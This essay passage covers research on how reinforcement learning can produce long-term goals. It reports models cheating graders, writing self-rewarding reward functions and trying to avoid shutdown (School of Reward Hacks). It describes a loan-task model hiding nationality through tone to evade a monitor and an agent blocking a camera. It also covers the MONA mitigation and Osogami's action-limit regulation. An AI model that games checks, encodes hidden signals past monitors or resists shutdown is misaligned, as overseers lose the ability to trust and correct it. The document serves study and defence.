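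Discovery doesn't always require an RL algorithm. A planner could choose PREPARE even if nobody had ever tried it, provided its model correctly predicted the effects of actions missing from its data. Without such a model, some learner has to try the action and find out what happens. Other systems can then learn the behaviour from that learner's records.

### When a system wants the results

An agent can follow a long routine without having the result as a goal in any sense that matters for safety. One test is to block the usual route and see whether the agent reaches the same result another way. The coin-game agent failed this test for the coin, because it kept to the old route when the coin was elsewhere. A ReAct agent may look for a knife in a second drawer if the first is empty, but its goal comes from the prompt and disappears when someone replaces the prompt.

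Some evidence suggests that RL strengthens lasting preferences. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that models trained with more RLHF expressed a greater desire to avoid being shut down. Their test recorded the models' answers to questions, which may not predict how the models would act.

Supervised learning can have a similar effect. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of cheating on harmless tasks, such as filling a poem with the words a grader would count. The models then cheated on new kinds of tasks and preferred graders who knew less. When asked to write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them high rewards. One model, GPT-4.1, also tried to avoid shutdown in some tests. The fine-tuning involved no RL, so rewards during that stage cannot have caused the change. But GPT-4.1 had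 been through RL earlier, and the examples may have brought out a tendency it already had.

To separate these influences, researchers would have to train one copy of a purely pretrained model by RL and another on recordings of the same successful behaviour. They could then compare how far each copy would go to reach the same result in an unfamiliar situation. Each of the experiments above tests only part of this comparison.

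### MONA: approval in place of later results

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested the narrower question of whether RL still produces unwanted long-term strategies when later rewards cannot reinforce earlier actions. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the agent only on the reward for the current step, as if γ were 0. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, an overseer adds a second reward for actions that seem likely to be useful later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what the action led to.

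Suppose START in the two-step task had a third action, TAMPER, which gives no reward itself but lets the agent set its own next reward to 10. The overseer understands why PREPARE is useful and sees no good reason for TAMPER.

| First action | Immediate reward | Return in ordinary RL | Overseer's approval | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUICK | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PREPARE | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
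| TAMPER | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary RL teaches the agent to choose TAMPER, while MONA teaches it to choose PREPARE. The overseer approves only actions whose purpose it can see, so it doesn't have to recognise tampering. If the overseer didn't understand what PREPARE was for, the agent would learn QUICK.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It received one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them, but the first reward did not depend on how thoroughly the tests covered the problem. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that were correct but all had the same answer, so that a trivial program could pass. With MONA, it received less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality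 tests.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide whether to grant the loan. The applications were made up so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, then used the tone to decide. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality in an application didn't affect its decisions.

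The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid where the agent pushed boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game after the first box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with two. Each box earned 1 and each step cost 0.01, so even 50 extra steps would cost only half of what the second box earned. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for agents trained with PPO:

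| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Both kinds of training used RL, and in the two language-model environments they used the same rewards. They differed in whether the reward for the second step could affect what the model learned to do in the first. The experiments therefore support the concern about delayed reward more directly than the concern about RL in general. RLHF for chatbots already resembles MONA because it scores each reply on its own, whereas QwenGyre assigns credit over the whole attempt.

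Farquhar and colleagues also showed how easily the link can return. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgement with the result when a frozen copy of a model completed the decision. The agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through its tone, even though training still counted only one step. The approval now depended on real outcomes, so it rewarded the same strategy as ordinary RL.

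### What MONA gives up

MONA can't teach a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake and a human overseer would probably not have approved. They therefore don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring can still deal with most problems. They see it as a method for later systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

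Training can also count rewards from a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made up for poor approval, and with the right horizon the agent did the task well without blocking the camera. Beyond a certain horizon, it learned to block the camera again.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming environment, for example, the model could still write a program that stored the expected answer to each test. An agent might also learn to mislead the overseer about the action it is taking now. Farquhar and colleagues add that MONA removes only the incentive that RL provides, so if a model already tends to pursue some long-term plan because of its earlier training, MONA isn't guaranteed to stop it.

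The approval in Heath's table came from a perfect overseer, which real projects wouldn't have. Heath therefore trained two classifiers, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to blocking the camera, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may have learned too little either to do the task or to cheat. The pilot doesn't show whether learned approval would stay safe with full training.

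### Regulating how long a system acts alone

If long-term behaviour can come from prompting, imitation or RL, a rule based on the training method will miss some of the systems it is meant to cover. A rule based on the amount of computation used in training has a similar weakness, because an agent can also gain ability by searching and reasoning for longer when in use, as Osogami (2025) points out in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*. The European Union's AI Act has such a rule, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Osogami, training computation is also the only specific measure that Cohen and colleagues suggest for deciding which planning agents are too dangerous to build.

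Osogami proposes regulating agents by how many actions they take without human intervention, regardless of how developers trained them. Developers would first exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves. Regulators would then allow sequences of up to T actions once there was good evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carried very low risk. An agent that reached the limit would have to stop or consult a person. Developers would have to tell the regulator which actions the agent can take, how they count those actions and what evidence they have that shorter sequences are safe. If several agents worked together, the limit would apply to their combined actions.

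This rule would apply equally to an RL-trained model and a model that copied it. It also doesn't require anyone to determine whether a network plans internally, which Turner's objection suggests would be hard. Osogami intends the rule to slow the development of autonomous agents.

The evidence it asks for would be difficult to obtain. An agent that chooses among only ten actions at each step has 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 actions, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Osogami also warns that an agent might behave well until a particular date, in which case T − 1 good actions would be little evidence that the next one will be good.

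The number of actions in a sequence is also an imperfect measure of how far its effects reach, because a single action can start a process that runs for months. Osogami does not settle which actions should count, but suggests excluding those with little outside effect, such as writing one token. The Gemini agents that beat *Minecraft* acted by writing programs, each of which could carry out many moves. A limit of 100 actions would restrict them severely if it counted moves, but far less if it counted programs.
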